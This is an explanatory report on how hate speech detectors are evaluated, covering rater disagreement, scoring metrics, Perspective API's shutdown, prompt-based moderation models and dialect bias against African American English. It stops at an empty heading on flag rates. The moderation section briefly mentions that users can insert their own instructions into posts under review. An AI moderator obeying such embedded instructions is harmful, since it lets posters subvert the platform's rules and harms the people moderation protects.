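# Whose judgments should ground evaluations of AI systems that detect hateful content

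## How hate speech detectors are tested and where the labels come from

Hate speech detectors are AI systems that automatically classify text as hateful or not hateful. Social media platforms use them to take posts down or queue them for human review, newspapers use them on their comment sections, and AI developers use them to keep abuse out of the text their models learn from. They range from the word-counting classifiers of the 2010s to the large language models that platforms now use for moderation.

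Testing a detector requires knowing the right answers, and since no laboratory test supplies them, researchers ask people. They show each post to several raters, usually paid by the task, and combine the raters' labels into a single gold label, which the evaluation treats as correct. The detector's score measures how closely its labels match the gold labels. The score therefore depends on the raters' judgments, and raters disagree a lot about hate speech.

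### From a pile of posts to a gold label

The much-reused dataset from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) was built in the usual steps. The researchers started from a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter accounts that had used such terms, collected the accounts' 85.4 million tweets, and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The workers were given a written definition and told to consider context, since no single word proves that a tweet is hateful. The class that most of them chose became the gold label, a method known as majority vote, and tweets without a majority were excluded.

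Only 5% of the tweets got the hate speech label from a majority of their raters, and only 1.3% from all of them. At least one rater therefore disagreed with the label on roughly three in four of the tweets that count as hate speech in this dataset. After the vote, a tweet that split its raters two to one counts the same as a unanimous one.

Some of the gold labels look plainly wrong. Raters gave the hate speech label to a tweet that asked why nobody boycotts a sports team over its racist name. Davidson and colleagues suspect the raters skimmed it and saw the slur. When the researchers' detector classified such tweets as merely offensive, the scoring counted that as an error. Raters also tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, which reflects their outlook more than haste.

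The choice of posts matters too. Because hate speech is rare, researchers use word lists to find posts for raters to label. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful. At that rate, raters working through a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless posts. But a word list finds only the hate that uses the listed words. Other shortcuts can also produce unrepresentative datasets. In one earlier dataset, 31% of the posts were hateful, but a single user had written 96% of the racist tweets.

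Rahman and colleagues trained five kinds of model on five older datasets, ran them over a large random collection of tweets, and sent raters a random selection of the tweets that any model had scored above a threshold. About 14% of these were hateful, in more varied forms than keyword searches find, and existing detectors did far worse on them. Labelling 9,667 tweets with three workers each cost about $5,000, or some 17 cents a label. Researchers use three raters because of budget limits, and while three is enough to break most ties, it is far too few to show how any particular group of people would have answered.

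### Hateful, offensive, toxic

Papers often switch between the terms "offensive language" and "hate speech", which mean different things. Offensive language is the broad category, which includes rudeness, swearing and name-calling. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats hate speech as offensive language that attacks people over their identity, whereas a personal attack may have nothing to do with the target's identity. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) also defines hate speech by its link to the target's group membership. Calling a stranger an idiot over their parking is offensive but not hateful, while a calmly worded paragraph arguing that some ethnic group has no right to live in the country is hateful even if it contains no rude words.

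The label "toxic" comes largely from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind a scoring service called Perspective API. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) points out that Jigsaw's instructions let raters apply the label if a comment met either half of that definition, so the service learned a broader notion of toxicity than the one its users read about.

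Datasets labelled for "hate speech" define the term differently. Among the definitions that *Define Your Terms* (2024) compares, one excludes blasphemy and historical denial, and another has a separate category for content that glorifies hateful events or organisations. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, lists race, religion, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, but leaves the list open-ended by adding "or other characteristics". Sources also differ on whether hate speech can target a political party. Rahman and colleagues give a tweet mocking Republicans for getting nothing done as an example of hate that keyword filters miss, while OpenAI's moderation service defines hate by a list of characteristics that includes race and caste but not party membership.

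A detector trained on one of these definitions and tested on another will lose points wherever the two differ, even if it applies the first correctly. Its score on the second dataset reflects how similar the definitions are rather than how well it detects hate, so scores from datasets with different definitions can't be ranked against each other.

### The measures

For example, the gold labels might mark 50 of 1,000 posts as hateful. A detector that flags 80 posts, including 30 of those 50, has 30 hits, 20 misses (hateful posts it didn't flag) and 50 false positives (harmless posts it flagged). It correctly leaves the other 900 harmless posts unflagged.

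| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all harmless posts | 50 ÷ 950 = 5.3% |
| Miss rate | misses ÷ all hateful posts | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
| Recall | hits ÷ all hateful posts | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
| Precision | hits ÷ all flagged posts | 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.46 |

Plain accuracy is close to useless here, because this detector gets 93% of posts right and one that never flagged anything would get 95%. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a detector that flags nothing scores poorly. But F1 also depends on the share of hateful posts in the sample. If half the posts were hateful and the detector's false positive and miss rates stayed the same, its F1 would rise from 0.46 to 0.73.

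An average score can hide poor performance on hate speech. Davidson and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.90, but about three quarters of their tweets were in the offensive class. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. The detector mislabelled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hate speech, but there were so many offensive tweets that most of its hate speech flags were wrong.

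Many detectors give each post a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a post counts as hateful. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly picked hateful post scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two hateful posts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the hateful post scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. A platform must still pick a threshold, and the AUC alone doesn't show how many harmless posts will be flagged at that threshold.

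Agreement between raters needs its own measures, because people who label carelessly will still agree often when nearly everything is harmless. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 5 posts in 100 hateful and give the same label to 92 posts, but agree on only one hateful post. If they assigned their five hateful labels at random, they would still agree about 90.5% of the time. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For these raters, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

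Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement, α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), and also gives about 0.16 here. It works with any number of raters, posts that some raters skipped, and graded scales, so it suits crowd work, where few people label everything. Davidson and colleagues also report 92% agreement, a figure calculated by the crowdsourcing company and not described as corrected for chance. Their classes were less lopsided than those in the example, but raters choosing labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on roughly 60% of tweets.

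### Perspective API and what its closure exposed

Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, was researchers' default detector for most of the past decade. It was free, covered 18 languages, and gave short texts a toxicity score between 0 and 1, with separate scores for attributes such as threat, insult and identity attack. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023) that it had become the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

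Jigsaw is now shutting it down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the last day of service is 31 December 2026, the company will not help directly with migration, and one reason for the closure is that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective to assess the problems caused by relying on one closed tool. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself. Another 140 used it as a measuring tool to study online discussion, filter training data, or grade language models, so its errors carried over into their findings. Some researchers also used the toxicity score to draw conclusions about hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that these concepts differ from toxicity. Perspective's best F1 at any threshold was 0.33 on tweets by members of the US Congress that people had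 coded for incivility.

The firmest evidence concerns results that changed after Jigsaw retrained the model, which it did without version numbers or a public log of changes. When a team led by Luiza Pozzobon rescored a standard set of test prompts in 2023, around 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark, so a developer could have moved up or down without changing its own model.

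Outsiders have also measured biases across languages. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. *Toxic Bias* found that German text scored as significantly more toxic than text in other languages, and the result held across translations. The cause might be who the raters were, their instructions or the texts they saw, but outsiders cannot tell because Jigsaw did not document these.

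Hartmann and colleagues' broadest criticism is that evaluations using Perspective can be circular. Researchers trained models on labels from Perspective and then used Perspective to grade the results, so a model that had learned Perspective's errors would score well for repeating them. The logic is sound, but they acknowledge that they haven't measured the size of the effect. They also concede that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that it beat academic hate speech models in realistic tests, though it did badly in absolute terms. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that old results can still be checked. They recommend using human labels for new evaluations where possible.

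### Moderation by written policy

Platforms are moving to language models that take the rules as text. In the older approach, policy staff wrote guidelines and a machine learning team trained a classifier on labelled examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the newer approach, in which the guidelines go into the model's prompt, sometimes with a few sample verdicts, and platforms change a rule by editing the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two downloadable models built to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced a much smaller model that scores a text against several categories at once, fast enough for live chat.

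The largest platforms are going the same way. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The tools it had begun testing are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In June the Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of review work for some kinds of content by the end of the year (cited in The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026). The successes Meta lists involve scams, impersonation, account takeovers and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech, where the right answer is much more open to dispute.

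According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still outperform prompted language models on some complex risks. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) calls prompting alone too unstable, partly because users can insert their own instructions into the text under review. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has welcomed the possible benefits but warned that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks the public, among other things, how to test and audit such systems.

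Written policies also differ on what counts as hate. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares the policies behind four moderation models. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 prohibits content that demeans or dehumanises people over sensitive personal characteristics. Google's ShieldGemma policy explicitly names racial slurs. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, has a category for toxic language and hate speech but doesn't define it. A post that uses a slur without demeaning anyone could violate Google's policy but not Meta's.

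The policy removes the need for labels only in training. To check whether a model applies a rule correctly, somebody still has to decide what the rule implies for each test post. ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, ran a session on this problem in October. Its *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) invited people to bring a rule and a few cases on which they had a view, and asked what happens when two reasonable people read the same policy differently. Even professional reviewers' labels shift with their instructions. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured share of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

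A second set of raters might label the same 1,000 posts, judge 25 of the detector's 50 false positives to be hateful, and agree with the first set about everything else. The detector's precision would then rise from 37.5% to 69%, its miss rate would fall from 40% to 27%, and its F1 would rise from 0.46 to 0.71, even though its verdicts hadn't changed. If the two sets of raters differed only by chance, hiring more raters would fix the problem. But if they differ because they belong to different groups, as work by Maarten Sap and colleagues in 2022 suggests they often do, the detector's score depends on whom the researchers asked, and the researchers have to decide whose labels it should match.

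## How labels vary with raters' identity, politics and country

The best-known evidence that labels vary with raters' politics and identity comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed two sets of raters in the United States. Raters judged how offensive and how racist each post seemed, without being given a definition of either word, and reported their politics, identities and beliefs. Other researchers have studied sexual orientation, religion, experience of abuse and country. Most find differences between groups, but the differences are usually small and a poor guide to how any one person will label a post.

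### Politics and beliefs about race

In the first survey, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed anti-Black views without swearing, such as a dislike of Black doctors. Five were harmless tweets in African American English (AAE), a family of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. The other five contained swearwords that didn't refer to any group, as in a complaint about mosquito bites. About 85% of the raters were white and 13% Black, and liberals outnumbered conservatives two to one.

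Sap and colleagues measured seven attitudes with questionnaires, most of them borrowed from social psychology. The questionnaire on racist beliefs dates from 1986 and includes a question about whether people agree that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. The table shows how strongly each attitude, and conservative politics, correlated with a person's average rating of each kind of post. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is none. A dash means there was no statistically significant link.

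| Rater's attitude or politics | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | AAE posts, rated racist | Posts with swearwords, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free speech even when it offends | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.44 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
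| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in one correct English | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

Race and gender mattered less. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters gave them 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly on how racist they found the posts. Women rated the posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Both racial groups found the posts very offensive on average, so they would give many posts the same yes-or-no label.

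White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English (AAE). The researchers had expected white raters to find them more offensive, because earlier work had linked racial prejudice to negative attitudes towards AAE. Raters with more racist beliefs did rate the posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

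The second survey, which was closer to ordinary dataset work, had a smaller pool of 173 raters label 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters labelled each post, and the posts could now include swearing and slurs. This time conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The gap was larger for AAE posts containing a reclaimed slur, meaning one that members of the targeted group use to express pride or closeness.

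In the second survey, raters with more racist beliefs again rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, though the link was weaker. Politics was no longer significantly linked to the ratings, and neither was the rater's race. This survey had fewer raters and only one question per attitude, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, for these posts, only the links with racist beliefs and with the belief that hate speech harms its targets held up in both surveys. The large political gap over anti-Black posts comes from ratings of five posts.

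Sap and colleagues then checked whose ratings Perspective API most resembled. For the anti-Black posts, its toxicity scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored above average on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with everyone else's. The p-value for that difference is 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. It is also one of 80 such comparisons, of which about four would pass the cutoff by chance alone, and the researchers mention no correction for this. They call the exercise a pilot study, and its evidence is too weak to show that Perspective's scores reflect the views of racist raters. For AAE posts, the clearest difference was by gender. Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with women's racism ratings than with men's.

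### Identity and experience

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports a far larger survey, which asked 17,280 Americans to rate the toxicity of 20 comments each. The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and five people rated each one. All five chose the same rating for only 15% of comments, but the researchers had deliberately included more comments of the kind that divided raters in a pilot.

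They then estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would call a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The odds for LGBTQ+ raters were 1.64 times those for other raters. So if 30% of other raters would call a comment toxic, about 41% of otherwise similar LGBTQ+ raters would. The other results look like this from the same 30% starting point:

| Rater's trait | Odds compared with raters without it | Share calling the comment toxic |
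|---|---|---|
| Religion very important (against not important) | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen others targeted | 0.78 | 25% |

Neither gender nor being conservative rather than liberal made a significant difference. The political result can be reconciled with the first survey by Sap and colleagues, which seems to conflict with it, because a conservative who is more lenient than average about anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing could still give average ratings across a random mix of comments. The result on past abuse calls for some caution because people answered that question after rating the comments, and the comments may have influenced their answers.

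If identity matters mainly when a post concerns the rater's own group, its effect should be clearest in comments that mention that group. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three pools of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, two thirds of which mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

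The average differences were small for such a direct test. Control raters had about 10% lower odds than LGBTQ raters of calling a comment an identity attack, and about 6% lower odds than African American raters. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on overall toxicity, but control raters were slightly more likely to call a comment an insult. The largest gap was on threats, where control raters had 29% lower odds than African American raters of applying the label.

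Averages like these can hide disagreements that cancel out. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's mean toxicity rating differed from that of either other pool by at least a point on a four-point scale, and the differences went in both directions. Comments that mention one of the identities were barely over-represented among these disputed comments, making up 71% of them and 67% of the whole sample. Goyal and colleagues instead compare the 71% with the share among comments on which the pools' averages matched, which was about half. With only five raters per pool, some gaps of this size could also arise by chance. But the recruiting company admitted only people who got at least 75% of a set of screening questions right, which may have removed some real disagreement.

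Savannah Larimore and colleagues, in *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (2021), compared white and non-white raters on a smaller set of tweets. According to Goyal and colleagues, the study found that the two groups rated tweets differently, especially on topics such as police brutality and antiracist politics. Together with the results on anti-Black posts, this suggests that whether a study finds a gap between racial groups depends a lot on which posts it uses.

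Raters' labels also vary with their opinions of the people a post attacks. For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues asked 857 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, Muslims, immigrants and liberals, on traits such as intelligence and friendliness. The participants then read a definition of hate speech and labelled 56 disputed posts about those groups from the social network Gab. Each extra point for intelligence, on an eight-point scale, went with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group, or about 23% more from one end of the scale to the other. Raters also agreed more on posts about groups they considered intelligent. Their ratings of a group's friendliness or peacefulness made no significant difference.

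Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that untrained raters protect the groups they respect and overlook attacks on others. They found the opposite pattern among 18 trained raters, mostly young, educated and liberal, who labelled 27,665 Gab posts. The majority vote was more likely to be "hateful" when a post mentioned a group that society stereotypes as less competent. The researchers measured these stereotypes by how often a group's name appears near words about competence in a large body of text. Training may have made the raters more alert to attacks on such groups, or the groups may attract more hate on Gab. The study can't separate the two explanations.

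The researchers also trained three detectors on the majority votes. All three produced more false positives on posts mentioning groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. The trained raters had also disagreed most about these groups.

### Country

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents the CREHate dataset, built to compare raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people in each country labelled each of 1,580 English posts as hateful or not, and the majority's answer became that country's label. All five countries gave the same label to only 56% of posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%.

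Panels of five will sometimes disagree by chance, so the researchers estimated how often. For each post, they drew two panels at random from all 25 raters, regardless of country, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random panels agreed on about 81% of posts, while pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average. Grouping raters by country therefore adds about two percentage points to the 19% disagreement expected by chance. For Singapore and South Africa, it adds seven. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the headline figure of 56% depends a good deal on the small size of the panels.

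Singapore's labels differed most from those of the other countries. The researchers recruited raters there through a different crowdsourcing platform from the ones they used elsewhere, so some of the difference may come from who uses the platform. Two of the researchers read 400 of the disputed posts and most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by raters' own opinions on divisive topics.

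Detectors' scores depended on which country's labels were used. GPT-4, then a leading language model, matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean ones on 74.7%. Naming the country in the prompt made almost no difference.

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 raters from 21 countries in eight world regions. At least three people from every region rated each of 4,554 English comments for offensiveness. The raters also filled in a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. Davani and colleagues report that ratings differed substantially between regions, and they link these differences to individuals' moral values. They chose half of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so disagreement is probably more common in their data than on an ordinary platform. They also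 required raters to be fluent in English, so the raters in many countries were unlikely to be typical of the population.

Raters could say that they did not understand a comment, a kind of label that is usually discarded before analysis. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced region of East Asia. The comments were in English, so raters in mostly English-speaking regions probably did not understand them less well. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, in which case some raters elsewhere were guessing.

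The broadest comparison is Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. The researchers went through 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and their country. D3CODE and CREHate are among them, but others cover chatbot conversations or AI-generated images, so the results are only partly about hate speech. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and started from a simple model:

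rating = overall average + rater's strictness + post's severity + noise

Raters' age, gender and ethnicity accounted for about 5% of the variation in strictness, on average across the eight datasets. Cultural zone also accounted for about 5%, and most of that remained after the researchers controlled for demographics. Demographics and cultural zone were each statistically significant in six of the eight datasets.

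The figures vary a lot between datasets. In D3CODE, cultural zone accounted for 5.2% and demographics for 0.8%, though D3CODE didn't record ethnicity. In CREHate, zone accounted for 0.4% and demographics for 5.6%. This needn't contradict Lee and colleagues, because "strictness" in this model means a tendency to rate everything higher or lower. Two countries that flag the same number of posts, but different ones, would look identical. For the same reason, the 5% figures probably understate how much culture matters for particular posts.

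Saakyan and colleagues looked for posts that only one part of the world would consider unsafe. They sorted countries into four groups by whether people lean traditional or secular and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression. One comment in the D3CODE dataset expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church and asked how many decades it would take to wise up. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries flagged it, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met the researchers' test for this kind of cultural sensitivity.

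That 10% is a rough figure, as the researchers acknowledge. Their test could count a post as sensitive if two of the three raters in one group flagged it and none of the nine raters in the other groups did. If two of the twelve raters flag a post for reasons unrelated to culture, they will belong to the same group 18% of the time. With a stricter threshold, the share of sensitive posts falls to about 3%.

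### Why group averages say little about individuals

Inferring what a person thinks from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested how much the group average helps predict a person's labels, using ratings from 5,002 of the raters surveyed by Kumar and colleagues. They trained a model to predict each person's labels from the text and that person's other labels. Then they added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between groups at random and retrained the model.

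Real groups did not improve predictions any more than shuffled ones. Predictions for women had an F1 of 0.62 with no group information, with real gender groups and with random groups, and predictions for men had an F1 of 0.68 in all three cases. Unlike the strictness model, this model could have learned that groups object to different kinds of comment. Group information may not have helped because the model already had examples of each person's labels, which could contain the same information. The comments were also a general mix, and the researchers expect group information to help more when the comments are about the groups in question.

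A later experiment removed the first of those limitations. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters, covering offensiveness, politeness, sentiment, intimacy and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

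When the model had seen a rater's other labels in training, demographics improved its predictions a little and the ID number improved them far more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no real difference. For raters the model had never seen, demographics barely helped. The researchers traced the earlier gain to people with an unusual combination of traits. If only one rater in the data is, say, a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. Demographics did not consistently improve predictions for raters who shared a common profile.

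In 2023, Eve Fleisig and colleagues found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and that raters' ID numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues have no firm explanation for why their own 2025 results conflict with this. Their experiment also left out politics, one of the stronger predictors in the work by Sap and colleagues. Other studies find no group difference even on average. Laura Biester and colleagues (2022), for example, found no significant differences between men's and women's labels on four language tasks.

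A group difference can be reliable even if it does little or nothing to help predict an individual's label. Suppose that 45% of group A and 55% of group B would call a post hateful. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would almost certainly detect the gap, since chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 100,000 surveys. But a guess at one person's label would be right 50% of the time without knowing the person's group and only 55% of the time knowing it. If the shares were 30% and 45%, knowing the group wouldn't help at all, because "not hateful" would be the best guess for everyone.

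The same small gap can greatly affect a gold label. A majority of three raters would label the first post "hateful" 43% of the time if all three belonged to group A and 57% of the time if they belonged to group B. With 101 raters, the figures would be 16% and 84%. Adding raters averages out individual differences but not the difference between groups, so a larger panel drawn from one group produces a more stable label that depends more on which group was chosen.

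Attitudes often predict labels better than demographics do. In the first survey by Sap and colleagues, Black raters found the anti-Black posts more offensive than white raters did, by 0.30 standard deviations. If both groups' ratings follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one 58% of the time. Race then accounts for about 1% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, while racist beliefs, which had a correlation of −0.51 with those ratings, account for 26%.

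Attitudes probably predict ratings better than race does because they bear more directly on the judgment. People of the same race hold very different views, and in this sample being Black had a correlation of only −0.19 with racist beliefs, which in turn had a correlation of −0.51 with offensiveness ratings. If race affected ratings only through those beliefs, its correlation with ratings should be about −0.19 × −0.51, or 0.10. The observed gap of 0.30 standard deviations is equivalent to about that correlation in a sample with this racial mix. Conservative politics had a correlation of 0.70 with racist beliefs, so the same calculation predicts a correlation of −0.36 with ratings, and the actual figure was −0.37. These results are consistent with racist beliefs explaining most of the association between ratings and both race and politics, but they don't prove that the beliefs cause the ratings.

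These correlations probably overstate somewhat how well attitudes predict ratings. Raters answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, and may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings. Each correlation also uses a person's average over five posts, which is easier to predict than a single label. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Aiqi Jiang and colleagues found in 2024 that attitudes directly related to the task were more informative than demographics about how people label sexism and misogyny. Kumar and colleagues found that adjusting Perspective's threshold for each demographic group improved its accuracy by 22%, while adjusting it for each individual improved accuracy by 86%.

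Demographic data is cheap to collect. Saakyan and colleagues accept that individual habits and moral values predict labels better, but they consider these too costly to measure at scale and recommend recruiting by demographics and cultural background. A short questionnaire might be a workable compromise. When Sap and colleagues cut each attitude scale to a single question in their second survey, racist beliefs still predicted how people rated the anti-Black posts, though less strongly.

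## False positives on African American English and reclaimed slurs

Detectors learn from raters' labels, so a habit shared by many raters can lead a detector to repeat the same error on millions of posts. The best-documented case involves African American English (AAE). In 2019, Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%, although AAE speakers understand both sentences as harmless.

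### From a label to an error

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced such errors to the data that detectors learn from. They examined the 2017 Davidson dataset, whose raters sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive and neither, and a dataset by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues of about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The model gives the probability that a tweet is in AAE or in white-aligned English, the English typical of mostly white neighbourhoods.

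In the Davidson dataset, the probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) had a correlation of 0.42 with the offensive label but −0.06 with the hate speech label. Raters were labeling AAE tweets as offensive rather than hateful, and this distinction is lost if researchers merge the two labels into one "toxic" class. In the Founta dataset, the correlations were about 0.35 with the abusive label and 0.14 with the hateful label.

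Sap and colleagues then trained a detector on each dataset and compared its errors on the two dialects.

| Detector's result on test tweets | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson data: not labelled offensive, but marked offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson data: given a negative label, but marked harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Davidson data: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Founta data: not labelled abusive, but marked abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
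| Founta data: given a negative label (including spam), but marked harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Founta data: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The detectors tended to flag harmless AAE tweets and miss white-aligned tweets that raters had objected to. Accuracy scores don't show this difference. The Davidson-trained detector was more accurate on AAE tweets, presumably because raters had labelled so many of them offensive that "offensive" was nearly always the expected answer.

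The 46.3% figure may include some hateful tweets that the detector marked as merely offensive, because the tweets "not labelled offensive" include the few labelled hate speech. More importantly, the figure is calculated as if the raters' labels were correct. If raters wrongly labelled a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the detector agreed, the detector was scored as correct. The false positive rate could well be higher if it were measured against the judgment of AAE speakers.

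The detector trained on the Davidson dataset also scored new tweets in African American English (AAE) as more likely to be offensive. In a large collection sorted by dialect, it gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Among tweets by survey participants who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. The smaller gap makes sense because many African Americans don't tweet in AAE. A tweet's estimated dialect had a correlation of only 0.21 with its author's reported race.

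### Telling raters the dialect

If raters mark AAE tweets as offensive because they misread them, then telling them about the dialect should change their labels. Sap and colleagues tested this on 1,351 tweets, with five raters per tweet in each of three conditions. A control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group was told to consider the author's likely race directly. All raters answered whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone, and the researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

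For tweets in African American English, the average score for "offensive to anyone" was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 both among raters who saw the dialect and among those who considered race. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% in the control group to 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group. The average score for raters' own offence fell less, from 0.33 to 0.25 in the race group, and the drop to about 0.30 in the dialect group was not statistically significant.

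The tweets were the same in every condition, so the information caused the change, but this doesn't establish which labels were right. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the experiment had no labels from fluent AAE speakers to compare with. About 75% of the raters were white, but a more diverse pool might not have behaved differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, white and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts.

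### Flag rates and base rates

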